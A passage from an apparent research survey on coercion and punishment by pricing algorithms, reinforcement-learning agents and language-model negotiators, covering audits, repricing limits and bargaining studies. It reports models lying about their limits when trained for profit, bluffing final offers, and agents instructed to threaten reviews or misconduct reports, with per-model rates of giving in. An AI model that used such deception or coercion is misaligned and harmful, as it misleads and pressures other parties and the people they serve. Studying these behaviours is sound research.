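The fast seller needs commitment to keep its price up when the slow seller complies, whereas a costly threat needs commitment to make the punishment credible. The fast seller would punish undercutting without any commitment, because dropping its price is then its most profitable response. But if the slow seller complies by charging 2.15, it is stuck at that price for the rest of the period, and the fast seller could cut its own price to 1.38 and earn 1.44 instead of 1.21, leaving the slow seller with 0.17. A slow seller that expected this would never charge 2.15. A fixed rule prevents the fast seller from making this cut, so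 the slow seller can count on avoiding the harm if it complies.

The fast seller can earn more than it would under collusion because the slow seller has such poor alternatives. A colluding partner would get 1, but the slow seller will comply for 0.76, and the fast seller keeps most of the difference. It makes the slow seller charge more than the collusive price, so customers switch to the fast seller. Joint profit is slightly lower than under collusion, and consumers are also worse off. Brown and MacKay found that the fast seller could still earn more than its share of collusive profit with either parameter at 0.5 instead of its maximum.

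Whether this counts as coercion depends on the baseline. The slow seller earns 0.76, slightly more than under ordinary competition, so by that baseline the fast seller's high price looks more like a payment for cooperating. Buyers are the ones who lose. Brown and MacKay also considered a harsher rule, under which the fast seller responds to any refusal by cutting its price to cost, which is zero here. The slow seller could then earn at most 0.33 by refusing, so it would have reason to accept terms much worse than it would get under competition. The fast seller would earn nothing while it punished, so it would need a commitment to carry out the threat.

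Gentler rules can also raise prices. If the fast seller instantly matches whatever the slow seller charges, both end up at the collusive price. The effect weakens only gradually as more sellers enter. In Brown and MacKay's example, a fast seller facing ten slow ones could still keep prices 18% above the competitive level.

### When the slow seller doesn't know it faces an algorithm

Brown and MacKay also simulated a slow seller that, unlike those discussed so far, doesn't know the fast seller's rule and sees only its own prices and profits. It compares its last two periods and moves its price in whichever direction raised its profit. If both sellers learn this way and set prices simultaneously, they end up at the competitive price.

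Against this learner, the fast seller follows a simpler rule, charging a fixed fraction of the learner's price. If it reacts instantly, the most profitable fraction is 12/13, or about 92%. When the learner raises its price from 1.00 to 1.20, the fast seller's price rises from 0.92 to 1.11, and the learner's profit rises from 0.71 to 0.78. Against a seller whose price was fixed at 1.00, the same increase would have lowered the learner's profit from 0.75 to 0.72. The learner therefore keeps raising its price until it reaches 1.73, where the learner earns 0.87 and the fast seller earns 1.07.

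In one simulation, with α at 0.7, the learner started below the competitive price and reached the fast seller's target in about 20 periods. It converged from every starting price that Brown and MacKay tried. Random shifts in demand made its path less regular but did not change where it ended up on average. Like the victims of extortion in the prisoner's dilemma, the learner gives in without representing a threat.

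Only the target learns in these simulations. Brown and MacKay derived the fast seller's rule from the demand formula, so they showed that a naive learner is easy to coerce, but not that a reinforcement learner in the fast seller's position would discover how to coerce it.

There is also no direct evidence of how often this happens in real markets. Brown and MacKay (2023) documented in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that some online retailers change prices far more often than others and respond automatically to their rivals. MacKay, interviewed in *What’s ‘algorithmic coercion,’ and why is it making things we buy more* (Gelman, 2026), named online retail and petrol stations as possible cases, but said the research had not examined which companies use the practice.

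However, Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had also adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when a station adopted one alone. Brown and MacKay's model predicts that a single fast seller is enough to raise prices, so the German result fits learned collusion better than coercion.

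*Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the Federal Trade Commission's allegation, in a current American lawsuit, that Amazon manipulated other online shops' algorithms into raising prices. According to the complaint, a tool called Project Nessie predicted how likely competitors were to follow an Amazon price increase. Amazon lost a motion to dismiss this claim in September 2024. Even if the allegation is true, it may not be a case of coercion, because raising a price in the expectation that others will follow is not in itself a threat to punish them if they don't.

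### High prices without a threat

A seller can also profit from a rival's learning rule without reacting to the rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market in which one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, a learning rule that in the long run does at least as well as the best fixed price would have done in hindsight. The other seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the learner does.

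A small example shows how this can keep prices high. Suppose that production costs nothing, the cheaper seller gets all the customers, and prices come in steps of 0.05 up to a maximum of 1, which is what a monopolist would charge. Competition should push prices almost to zero. Now let the fixed seller toss a coin each period and charge either 0.50 or 1.00. The learner has two sensible options:

- Charge 0.45, win every time and earn 0.45.
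- Charge 0.95, win half the time and earn 0.475 on average.

The learner settles on a price of 0.95. The fixed seller then makes the sale whenever its coin toss gives 0.50, so it earns 0.25 on average. Buyers pay 0.725 on average, nearly three quarters of the monopoly price.

The fixed seller makes no threat, because its price never depends on what the learner does. It could earn more for a short time by always charging 0.90, but the learner would soon find 0.85 more profitable, and prices would fall from there. The learner's reaction gives the fixed seller a reason not to charge 0.90, but it is ordinary competition rather than punishment, because the learner would undercut anyway to raise its own immediate profit.

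Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved a general version of this result, in which both sellers receive a fixed fraction of monopoly revenue whenever one uses a no-regret learner and the other uses a policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would. The fractions in the proofs are small, but numerical results suggest that prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. With some learners and price distributions, neither seller could gain by switching to a different algorithm, so the high prices don't depend on either one making a mistake.

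Sellers can also reach high prices by mistake, without punishing each other. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers that don't observe their competitors. Each estimates demand from only its own past prices and sales, then charges whatever seems most profitable. If the sellers' prices happen to rise together, each loses few customers and concludes that customers don't mind paying more. Sellers that started by experimenting around the same price, below the competitive level, could end up at the monopoly price.

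A threat can also exist without raising average prices. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) models a software company that recommends prices to competing firms and threatens to stop serving any firm that ignores them. The company earned the most by recommending higher prices where demand was strong and lower prices where it was weak, which left the average price the same as under competition. To detect a threat, an investigator therefore has to test how sellers respond to one another, as Calvano and colleagues did by forcing price cuts.

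### Auditing sellers for regret

A regulator usually can't force a company's algorithm to cut its price, but it may be able to get records of what the algorithm charged and sold. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), by Hartline, Long and Zhang, proposed using such records to check whether each seller was responding well to the market, as measured by its swap regret (also called calibrated regret). An auditor takes all the periods in which the seller charged a particular price and calculates how much more it would have earned by charging some other price in those periods. The auditor repeats this for every price the seller used and adds up the gains. A seller passes if its average swap regret shrinks towards zero over time.

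The ordinary no-regret standard is weaker because it considers only one replacement price for all periods. In the market from the coin-toss example, two sellers might always charge the same price and split the customers. If they charge 1.00 in a quarter of periods, 0.50 in another quarter and 0.20 in the remaining half, each earns 0.2375 on average. The best single replacement price is 0.95, which would win all the customers when the rival charges 1.00 but would also earn 0.2375 on average, so neither seller has any ordinary regret. But each could have averaged 0.425 by charging 0.95 instead of 1.00, 0.45 instead of 0.50, and 0.15 instead of 0.20, so both fail the swap-regret test.

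If every seller in the market has vanishing swap regret, average prices must approach the competitive level. The auditor doesn't need to know a seller's costs to run the test. The auditor tries every cost in a plausible range, and the seller passes if at least one of them would justify its prices. This favours the seller, since a high price is easier to justify if costs might be high.

The auditor still has to estimate what a seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The original audit worked only for algorithms that charged every available price some of the time. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped this requirement by using the highest swap regret consistent with the records. It also showed that an opponent can manipulate sellers into charging prices above the competitive level if they meet only the ordinary no-regret standard.

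Auditors can learn little about the market as a whole from one seller's pass. In the coin-toss example, the learner passes because 0.95 is its best reply to the fixed seller, which charges 0.50 or 1.00 at random. The fixed seller fails because, with the learner at 0.95, it could have charged 0.90 and won every sale. An auditor who checked only the learner would find nothing wrong in a market where buyers pay, on average, almost three quarters of the monopoly price.

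A seller can also fail the test without threatening anyone, as the fixed seller does. In Brown and MacKay's example, the fast seller would fail because it could have earned 1.44 by undercutting the slow seller. If the auditor treats the fast seller's price as fixed at 1.93, the slow seller would fail too, because it appears to have passed up a profit of 1.29. The audit could show a regulator that these two sellers weren't competing, but not which one was coercing the other.

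### Limits on repricing speed

An online marketplace can prevent this kind of coercion more directly, because it controls how often sellers may change their prices and which pricing software they may use. In Brown and MacKay's example, taking away the fast seller's speed advantage would lower prices from about twice the competitive level to at most 14% above it, even if that seller never changed its pricing rule. Taking away its commitment to the rule would have a similar effect. Limiting how often sellers can change their pricing rules would backfire, because it would strengthen that commitment. A marketplace could weaken the commitment by letting sellers revise their rules easily, but a seller could still choose not to, so limiting how often prices can change is more dependable.

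A speed limit has to apply to every seller, since α measures one seller's speed relative to another's. If everyone can reprice once an hour, at the same moment, nobody has an advantage. Slowing down only some sellers could make matters worse. Brown and MacKay cite a study by Byrne and colleagues, which found that unequal repricing speeds raised prices after a legal settlement left one petrol retailer unable to see and react to its rivals' prices quickly.

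Two learning agents can settle on high prices together even when they are equally fast, as Calvano and colleagues' agents did. Changing which sellers compete may reduce this collusion. When a third seller entered and left their simulated market at random, the agents' gains fell to less than 60% of the extra profit available from full collusion, and their retaliation became milder.

A marketplace may not want to impose any of these limits. Brown and MacKay calculated how a platform's choice depends on the weight it gives consumers' gains relative to sellers' profits. If it weights them equally, it allows no speed advantage and no commitment. If it gives consumers half as much weight, it allows one seller a modest speed advantage, with α at 0.23, and lets that seller's pricing rule persist, with γ at 0.71. A platform that cares only about sellers' combined profit, perhaps because it earns a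 commission on their sales, sets α close to 0.8. It stops short of the maximum because extreme coercion lowers that combined profit. But if the platform competes with other sellers and cares only about profit from its own products, it gains most by giving itself the fastest repricing and the firmest commitment.

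## Learned deference and punishment in simulated groups

A pricing agent can hurt a rival only by changing its own price. In other simulated groups, trained agents can fight over a resource, freeze one another or steal. The simplest of these groups play Chicken, the game of two drivers on a collision course. Biologists call it hawk-dove, because a hawk fights for the resource and a dove gives way. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

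| | Other plays dove | Other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **Hawk** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

The best reply to a hawk here is to play dove, because −2 is better than −10, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the best reply to a defector is to defect. If the other player chooses hawk with probability p, hawk earns 5 − 15p on average and dove earns −2p, so dove is better once p is above 5/13, or about 38%. An agent known to play hawk therefore gets its way. But if the other agent plays hawk anyway, the first agent ends up 8 points worse off than if it had played dove, so carrying out the threat harms the agent that made it.

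### Pecking orders

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate populations of six agents. In each episode, the six agents formed three random pairs, and each pair played Chicken once. An agent could see only its opponent's identity number. Each agent had its own neural network, which PPO adjusted to raise that agent's score. The reward had no term for rank.

The agents learned to play hawk against some opponents and dove against others. Rachum and colleagues counted one agent as dominant over another if, when the two met, it played hawk over 55 percentage points more often. The 300 populations formed 248 different hierarchies, none of which appeared more than three times, so chance largely determined which agents became dominant. The shape of the hierarchies was much less random. Six agents can have 32,768 sets of pairwise relationships, and only 720 of these, about 2%, are strict rankings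 from first to last. Yet all but 17 of the 248 hierarchies were strict rankings. One possible reason is that an agent that learns to play hawk against one opponent also becomes more likely to play hawk against the others.

Every agent above the bottom enforces the hierarchy. If a subordinate plays hawk, the dominant agent usually plays hawk too, and the loss of 10 pushes the subordinate back towards dove. Agents can also pass a hierarchy on. Rachum and colleagues moved some trained agents into a new population and trained newcomers to fill the other places. With two veterans and four newcomers, the newcomers typically reproduced 80% of their predecessors' relationships with one another, compared with 50% by chance. The veterans treated each newcomer as they had treated the agent that previously had its number, which was apparently enough to make some newcomers bold and others deferential,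 even towards one another.

Agents in a settled hierarchy rarely fight, as one would expect if threats work, so a log with few fights doesn't show that no agent is under pressure. A better clue is that the same agent in a pair gives way every time the two meet.

This threat differs from the supplier's because both players move at once and remember nothing, so the dominant agent can't wait for a refusal and then punish it. It plays hawk regardless, and the subordinate's choice determines whether they fight. As long as the subordinate keeps giving way, hawk is the dominant agent's best move, so it loses nothing by committing to it. Against a scripted opponent that always played hawk, the dominant agent would lose by fighting and should eventually learn to give way.

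Agents can fall into similar roles when their designers only want them to avoid collisions. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two agents to cross a grid to the opposite edge. Each agent earned a reward for arriving, a large penalty for colliding and a small penalty for every step. The agents faced each other in one set-up and had to cross at right angles in the other. One agent learned to go straight and the other learned to step aside or wait, although the rules treated them identically and they could have shared the work of avoiding each other. The agent that went straight was the one that happened to find the reward first.

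This is weak evidence of a threat, because going straight would be the shortest route even if the other agent weren't there. But it shows that a symmetrical reward can produce one-sided deference, and that the agent that learns faster can gain the same advantage as one that commits first.

### Learning to punish

In Chicken, agents fight over the prize itself, whereas an agent that punishes gives something up to hurt another for its past actions. As with the supplier's stoppages, the loss comes before the benefit. But here the whole group benefits, so each agent does best if the others do the punishing.

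*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) tested whether a bounty for punishing defectors would lead agents to punish and cooperate. Groups of five agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs and could punish after each round. Punishing reduced the punisher's payoff by 10 and the target's by 3. If the target had defected, the punisher received a bounty, which was 7 in one version (a net loss of 3) and 12 in the other (a net gain of 2). Punishing defectors also improved an agent's reputation, which agents in some groups could use to choose partners. With the smaller bounty, no group learned to punish or to cooperate, so a good reputation did not make up for the loss of 3. With the larger bounty, all the groups learned to cooperate.

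Agents that could punish only their own partners at first punished cooperators so often that they discouraged cooperation. They started to target defectors after about 140 episodes, and cooperation rose sharply only around episode 350. When uninvolved agents punished instead, cooperation was higher, but these agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators, and the group earned less in total.

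In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) found that agents learn to enforce a rule before they learn to obey it. Groups of eight agents foraged for 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of later berries to 1 point. Agents could fire a beam that took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. In some runs, the environment visibly marked any agent that ate the poisonous berry and gave 35 points to whoever hit that agent, for a net gain of 15.

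Without the marks, agents soon stopped firing and never learned to avoid the poison. With the marks, hits on marked agents rose at first, then fell as agents learned to avoid the forbidden berry. Agents learned this from the punishment and not from the poison itself because the punishment came much sooner after the mistake.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents determine what counted as an offence, whereas the environment's rules defined it in both earlier studies. An agent could zap another, freezing it for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards removed the target for 25 steps and deducted 10 points from its score. All the agents could see a public record of when others had zapped and when they had held back. Each used this record to train a classifier that predicted whether the group would zap an agent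 in a given situation. The agent then received a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted a zap, and a penalty for zapping when it didn't.

In one game, berries grew fastest if everyone planted the same colour, but half the agents got double the reward from red berries and the other half from green. Agents with the classifier were more likely to agree on a colour than agents without it, and they earned more even after subtracting the harm from punishments. They zapped about as often as the other agents, so the improvement came from choosing different targets. In the second game, where agents had to agree on which kind of pollution to clean up, agents with the classifier earned more but also zapped more often.

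All these agents punished because something in their reward encouraged it. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), language-model agents discussed rules for their own groups. In 30 runs, they never proposed that one agent should punish another at its own expense, but in about half the runs they proposed penalties that the simulation or an overseer would administer.

### Retaliation for broken agreements

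Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate before each round of simultaneous moves, but their promises aren't binding. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, started with agents trained to play without communicating and let them make agreements about the next turn. One protocol allowed two players to agree only not to attack each other, while a second allowed them to agree on exact moves. When agreements were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't.

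When agreements were not binding, agents that kept them were easy to exploit. Agents that broke agreements whenever a simulation showed a gain won two to three times as often as those that kept them. Kramár and colleagues therefore built agents that retaliate after a breach by spending the rest of the game trying to maximise their own chance of winning minus the offender's. The offender's losses then offset the retaliator's own, as B's losses did for a supplier rewarded for its profit minus B's. When most players were retaliators, the agents that broke agreements won less often than the retaliators did.

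The next step was to tune an agent to exploit six retaliators. It kept every agreement until breaking one offered a large enough immediate gain and the other players were too weak to do much about it. Kramár and colleagues adjusted both thresholds to maximise its wins:

| | Peace agreements | Agreements on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first breach | 82 | 93 |
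| Average length of games with a breach | 101 | 110 |
| Extra wins relative to a retaliator | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The threat of retaliation kept this agent honest for most of the game but became less effective near the end, as threats do when little time remains. However, Kramár and colleagues had programmed the retaliation, so the agents did not discover it themselves. Retaliating can also harm the agent that does it, so agents that kept learning might stop.

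### Resisting a predatory coalition

Retaliation is harder when no victim is strong enough to retaliate alone. Kretchmer and Crandall studied this problem in *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, using the Junior High Game. Ten players start with a popularity of 100, and in each round they divide their tokens between keeping them for defence, giving them to others, and stealing popularity. Tokens from popular players have more effect. Two players are "thieves" that follow a fixed script. They keep all their tokens in the first round, which lets them recognise each other, and then both attack the weakest outsider. If the other eight fail to coordinate, the thieves can eliminate them one at a time.

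An evolutionary process set the parameters of the other eight agents over 200 generations, keeping those that ended their games with the most popularity. Kretchmer and Crandall varied three things: whether agents had a fear mechanism for assessing threats, whether they could send messages, and whom they trained with. Fear had no significant effect by itself. The results without it were:

| Training partners | Messages | Final popularity | Thieves defeated | Tokens kept | Tokens given | Tokens used to steal |
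|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 81 | 96% | 81% | 18% | 2% |
| Random | Yes | 85 | 99% | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Copies of itself | No | 149 | 93% | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| Copies of itself | Yes | 181 | 97% | 34% | 62% | 4% |

Nearly all the thieves lost in every case, but agents trained with random partners beat them by hoarding tokens, which starved the rest of the group as well as the thieves. Agents trained with copies of themselves attacked the thieves together and then helped one another grow. A likely reason is that the copies share parameters, so an agent that spends tokens on a joint attack can't be exploited by partners that leave the attack to others.

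The thieves make no demands, and nothing a victim does would persuade them to stop, so they are using force rather than threats. The group can defeat the thieves but can't deter them, because they never learn.

### Fair norms and one-sided demands

Agents that can punish others can use that ability to protect a shared resource or to take it over. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) placed 12 agents in an orchard where apples regrow faster near other apples and never regrow in an area picked bare. A beam removed its target for 25 steps, and the shooter lost only the time it took to aim. When everyone had the beam, the agents first learned to ignore it, then stripped the orchard, and finally began shooting one another over the remaining apples. Harvests then recovered because the shooting left fewer agents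 picking at any one time.

When only one of the 12 had the beam, it learned to keep the others out of a territory. It harvested that territory sustainably and collected more apples than they did. Some of this was force, since a removed agent can't pick apples whatever it decides. The exclusion was coercion only to the extent that the others learned to stay away. Perolat and colleagues also found more inequality on maps where agents could more easily shut others out of the best areas. So who has the power to harm and how easily agents can defend territory both affect whether punishment serves the group.

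What agents learn to enforce also depends on what counts as an offence. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents learned to enforce cooperation because they received the bounty only for punishing defectors. In a further condition, Köster and colleagues marked agents for eating one harmless berry as well as the poisonous one. The agents enforced both taboos because punishing either offence earned the same reward. The pointless taboo helped them avoid the poison, apparently by giving them more practice at punishing, although it raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. If the environment had marked agents for failing to give tribute to one player, the same bounty could presumably have taught them to enforce tribute.

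Letting the group define offences doesn't guarantee a good norm either. Vinitsky and colleagues found that some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred, because the classifier had amplified accidents early in training. They warn that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

What agents can observe also affects whom they punish. The more identity numbers Rachum and colleagues replaced with random ones, the weaker dominance became. In Vinitsky and colleagues' environment, an agent took on the colour of the last berry it had planted, so others could see what it had recently done. This makes it easier to punish conduct than to single out a particular individual, though the two environments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect. In the pollution game, agents also earned more with the full public record of zaps than when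 they learned only from the zaps they witnessed, though even then they earned more than agents without a classifier.

A group can also lose its ability to enforce a norm as some members grow stronger. Kretchmer and Crandall removed the thieves and grouped five agents that had trained with copies of themselves with five that imitated human players. In many games all ten prospered. In others, some of the human-like agents became powerful and then eliminated the trained agents. In games without messages or fear, the human-like agents finished with an average popularity of 321, against 200 for the trained agents. When the trained agents could send messages, the averages were 244 and 230. Kretchmer and Crandall concluded that the best defence is to keep any agent from becoming that strong. Their fear mechanism was meant to do this but never learned to.

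## Language models in bargaining: what reward teaches and whether threats work

The learners in earlier sections chose a price, a move or which player to zap. A language model writes text, so it can also argue, bluff and make verbal threats. Some researchers have trained these models to bargain for profit, which shows what behavior the reward teaches. Others have instructed models to coerce one another, which shows whether coercion works.

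### A buyer rewarded for paying less

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters to haggle over 802 products from Amazon listings. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model. Only the buyer knew its budget B, only the seller knew its cost C, and the environment blocked any sale below cost. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer wrote some private reasoning, a message to the seller and one formal action: make an offer, reject the seller's, accept it or quit. If the two agreed on a price P, the buyer's reward was

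(B − P) / |B − C|

When a profitable deal was possible, the buyer received a reward of 1 for paying only the seller's cost and 0 for paying its whole budget. It also received 0 if there was no deal, and −1 if it offered more than its budget. For some products, the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's budget, so the buyer's best option was to leave without a deal. The reward did not depend on how the buyer argued.

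The untrained buyer opened close to its budget and averaged a reward of 0.01. Liu and colleagues describe four phases over 60 training steps of 512 negotiations each:

1. Up to step 12, the opening offers fell sharply, because lower prices earned more.
2. From step 12 to 20, the offers were so low that the seller kept walking away. Deals became rarer than at any other time in training, and the reward stopped rising.
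3. From step 20 to 30, the buyer opened a little higher and deals recovered.
4. From step 30 to 60, the opening offers fell again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

On 128 new products, the trained buyer averaged 0.77, while GPT-5.4, a much larger model, averaged 0.40 as the buyer. Both reached a deal about 92% of the time, but the trained buyer took an average of 84% of the available gain per deal and GPT-5.4 took 44%. A buyer that takes 84% per deal could match GPT-5.4's average even if about 52% of its negotiations ended without a deal. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer still earned more than GPT-5.4 did as the buyer (0.41 against 0.18), but it reached a deal in 75% of negotiations, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4.

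Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion, but their results don't separate the effect of the buyer's words from that of its offers. The buyer may partly have learned how low this particular seller would go. Its success against GPT-5.4 suggests that at least some of what it learned also applies to other sellers.

### Is a final offer a threat?

In one pair of transcripts, a bottle of cologne was listed at $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then offered $56 and told the seller that this was its maximum. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, saying "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." In its private reasoning, the seller noted that the buyer had capped its offer, and it accepted to avoid risking the deal.

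This is the nearest thing to a threat in the transcripts, since it implies that the buyer will otherwise leave. But if the buyer left, the seller would keep the cologne and be no worse off than if the buyer had never come. By the baseline test, the buyer was making an offer and bluffing about its limit. The bluff wasn't credible, because if the seller had held out for the $35 it had just asked for, the buyer would have earned 0.64 by paying and 0 by quitting. Schelling's house buyer made a similar claim but backed it with a $5,000 bet.

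Liu and colleagues also prompted a seller to insult and threaten the buyer, although it could not carry out its threats. The trained buyer's reward fell from 0.77 to 0.50 and its deal rate from 92% to 73%. Judging by these figures, the seller's share of the possible gain rose from roughly 0.15 to 0.23, so the hostility seems to have helped the seller slightly. It may have worked only by making the seller more stubborn. A seller instructed only to be stubborn cut the trained buyer's reward much further, to 0.12, and took about 0.28 itself. The untrained buyer showed the same pattern, exceeding its budget in 10% of negotiations with an ordinary seller, 19% with the hostile one and 37% with the stubborn one.

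### Harder bargaining and less honesty

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied whether training for profit also makes agents less honest. The agents played buyers and sellers haggling over cheap groceries. In each round, both sides named a price and sent a message at the same time. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each side had a limit, the price at which it could always trade on the open market instead. Another language model rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant an outright lie about the limit and 2 meant keeping quiet without misleading.

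The agents were fairly dishonest before any training. Five off-the-shelf models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew the other side's limit and the other side didn't know theirs. In another trial, where neither side knew the other's limit, a seller whose minimum price for a loaf of bread was $1.32 wrote that it couldn't go below $2.30. Contrary to what game theory predicts, the better-informed agents usually got a smaller share, despite misleading the other side. This was because the uninformed side made ambitious opening offers and the informed side moved towards them.

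Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion parameters, rewarding it for its share of the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits. Training only the buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of that gap and lowered its honesty rating by 0.35. Training only the seller moved the price the other way by 35% or 47%, depending on the training algorithm, and lowered the seller's honesty rating by 0.44 or 0.72. In the more extreme case, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better on the open market. Training the seller also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal by 28 percentage points.

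In another experiment, one model learned to play both roles against itself. The result favoured the seller, and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. With one of the algorithms, when only the buyer knew both limits, the two agents together realised 83% of the possible gain, down from 90% before training. The largest loss, 14 percentage points, came when the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer and neither knew the other's limit. Each side's reward counted only its own profit, so it did not fall when the other side lost profit from a failed deal.

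The trained agents' messages stayed bland. In a negotiation over salt, the seller proposed discussing "a mutually agreeable deal" while asking $7.00 from a buyer whose limit was $6.17. The buyer gave in to the pressure of the high price and settled at $6.50, even though it had a better alternative.

Both studies show hard bargaining, helped by false or misleading claims about what an agent can accept, but neither shows coercion. Reward training doesn't always produce even hard bargaining. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that online reinforcement learning biased its agents towards closing deals, which worked against the selectivity they had learned from imitating examples.

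### What an agent would need in order to coerce

In both studies, the worst an agent could do to the other was refuse to trade, so a buyer could not have carried out a threat to post a bad review. Training could in principle still have rewarded the buyer for making such a threat, because a gullible seller might have cut its price.

Real coercion would be possible if the agents had an existing trade that one of them could interrupt, as the parts supplier could, or if one of them had a tool that could harm the other whether or not they made a deal. Training would also have to credit the threat with its later gains, which it can't do if each negotiation is a separate episode with a new partner.

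Garcia Segura and colleagues did give language models a harmful action and a long horizon, in their game of Chicken. The shaper averaged 2.95 even when its opponent started out swerving only about a quarter of the time, compared with 3.00 when the opponent started out swerving three quarters of the time. So even an opponent that rarely swerved at first learned to give way.

The models in these games could only name a move, so they could not announce or explain a threat. The same method also worked in matching pennies, where threats have no use. One player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the players have nothing to bargain over. Two ordinary learners came out about even, but the shaper averaged 0.99 out of a possible 1. So, as in the Coin Game, a high score against a learner is by itself poor evidence of coercion. A direct test would combine reward training, free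 conversation and a way to do harm, which none of these three studies does.

### Instructing an agent to coerce

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models instructions and tools instead of training them. In their scheduling game, two assistants negotiated a one-hour meeting between the people they worked for, their principals. Each assistant saw only its own principal's calendar, which had eight slots. One slot was preferred, one to four others were acceptable, and the rest were undesirable because the principal already had something booked. Each side's preferred slot was undesirable for the other, and exactly one slot was acceptable to both. Each assistant held one slot at a time, and the negotiation ended with a meeting as soon as both held the same slot.

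Agent A, the influencer, scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly one or no meeting. Agent B, the target, had the same instructions throughout. A's instructions were to negotiate fairly, to persuade, to deceive or to coerce. For coercion, A had two extra tools. It could put a review on the permanent professional record of B's principal, where managers would see it, or report B for misconduct, which might lead to B's suspension. B received a notice whenever A used either tool. Six models played A and three played B, for about 2,000 negotiations or more under each instruction:

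| A's instructions | A's preferred slot | Acceptable slot | No deal | A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

Agents instructed to coerce got their preferred slot about 20 times as often as those that negotiated fairly, but nearly half of their negotiations ended with no meeting. On average they did only slightly better than if they had accepted the compromise. Deceptive agents did much better because their negotiations rarely broke down. In every run that ended without a meeting, whatever the instruction, A was still holding out for its preferred slot.

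The coercion runs aren't strictly comparable with the others. Smith and colleagues mistakenly stopped them after 8 messages instead of 12. Every coercion run without a deal had reached that limit, so some of those targets might have given in later. If one in five had, A's average would have risen to about 0.63, but more than half would have had to give in for it to match the average in the deception runs. The instructions to coerce also forbade A to suggest another slot, which explains why so few of these runs ended in a compromise.

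### Whether the threat paid

The break-even rule for threats applies here with a small change. Using either tool doesn't reduce A's points, but if B refuses to give in, A loses the compromise, worth about 0.51. If B gives in, A gets 0.49 more than the compromise. A therefore needs to succeed about 51% of the time to break even, and its actual success rate of 53.5% was only just high enough.

That average hides large differences between the targets. The table gives the share of runs that ended on A's preferred slot, followed by the share that ended with no deal:

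| Target | Persuade | Deceive | Coerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% / 62% | 53% / 25% | 13% / 83% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47% / 23% | 82% / 2% | 79% / 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62% / 19% | 84% / 6% | 73% / 26% |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini gave in far more often than the 51% that A needed, and Claude Sonnet far less. An agent that tried coercion only on the first two would have averaged about 0.76, and one that tried it only on Claude Sonnet about 0.15. A coercive assistant would therefore do better by choosing its targets, like the best strategies in the prisoner's dilemma tournament. Claude Sonnet was willing to settle when A tried persuasion, offering a slot acceptable to both sides in 94% of runs, but A usually turned it down.

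Much of A's success may have come from refusing to move rather than from its threats. Once A refuses, B has to choose between an unfavorable slot and no meeting. If B's outcomes are scored as A's are, that slot and no meeting are both worth 0, so B loses nothing by giving in. Persuading agents also often refused to move, which allows a rough comparison. Among runs that ended either on A's slot or with no deal, Claude Sonnet gave in about 2% of the time to persuasion and 14% to coercion. The figures were 67% and 80% for Gemma, and 77% and 74% for GPT-5.4 mini. The coercive instructions therefore seem to have added some pressure on Claude Sonnet and Gemma but none on GPT-5.4 mini. This is only suggestive, because persuading agents could choose when to hold out.

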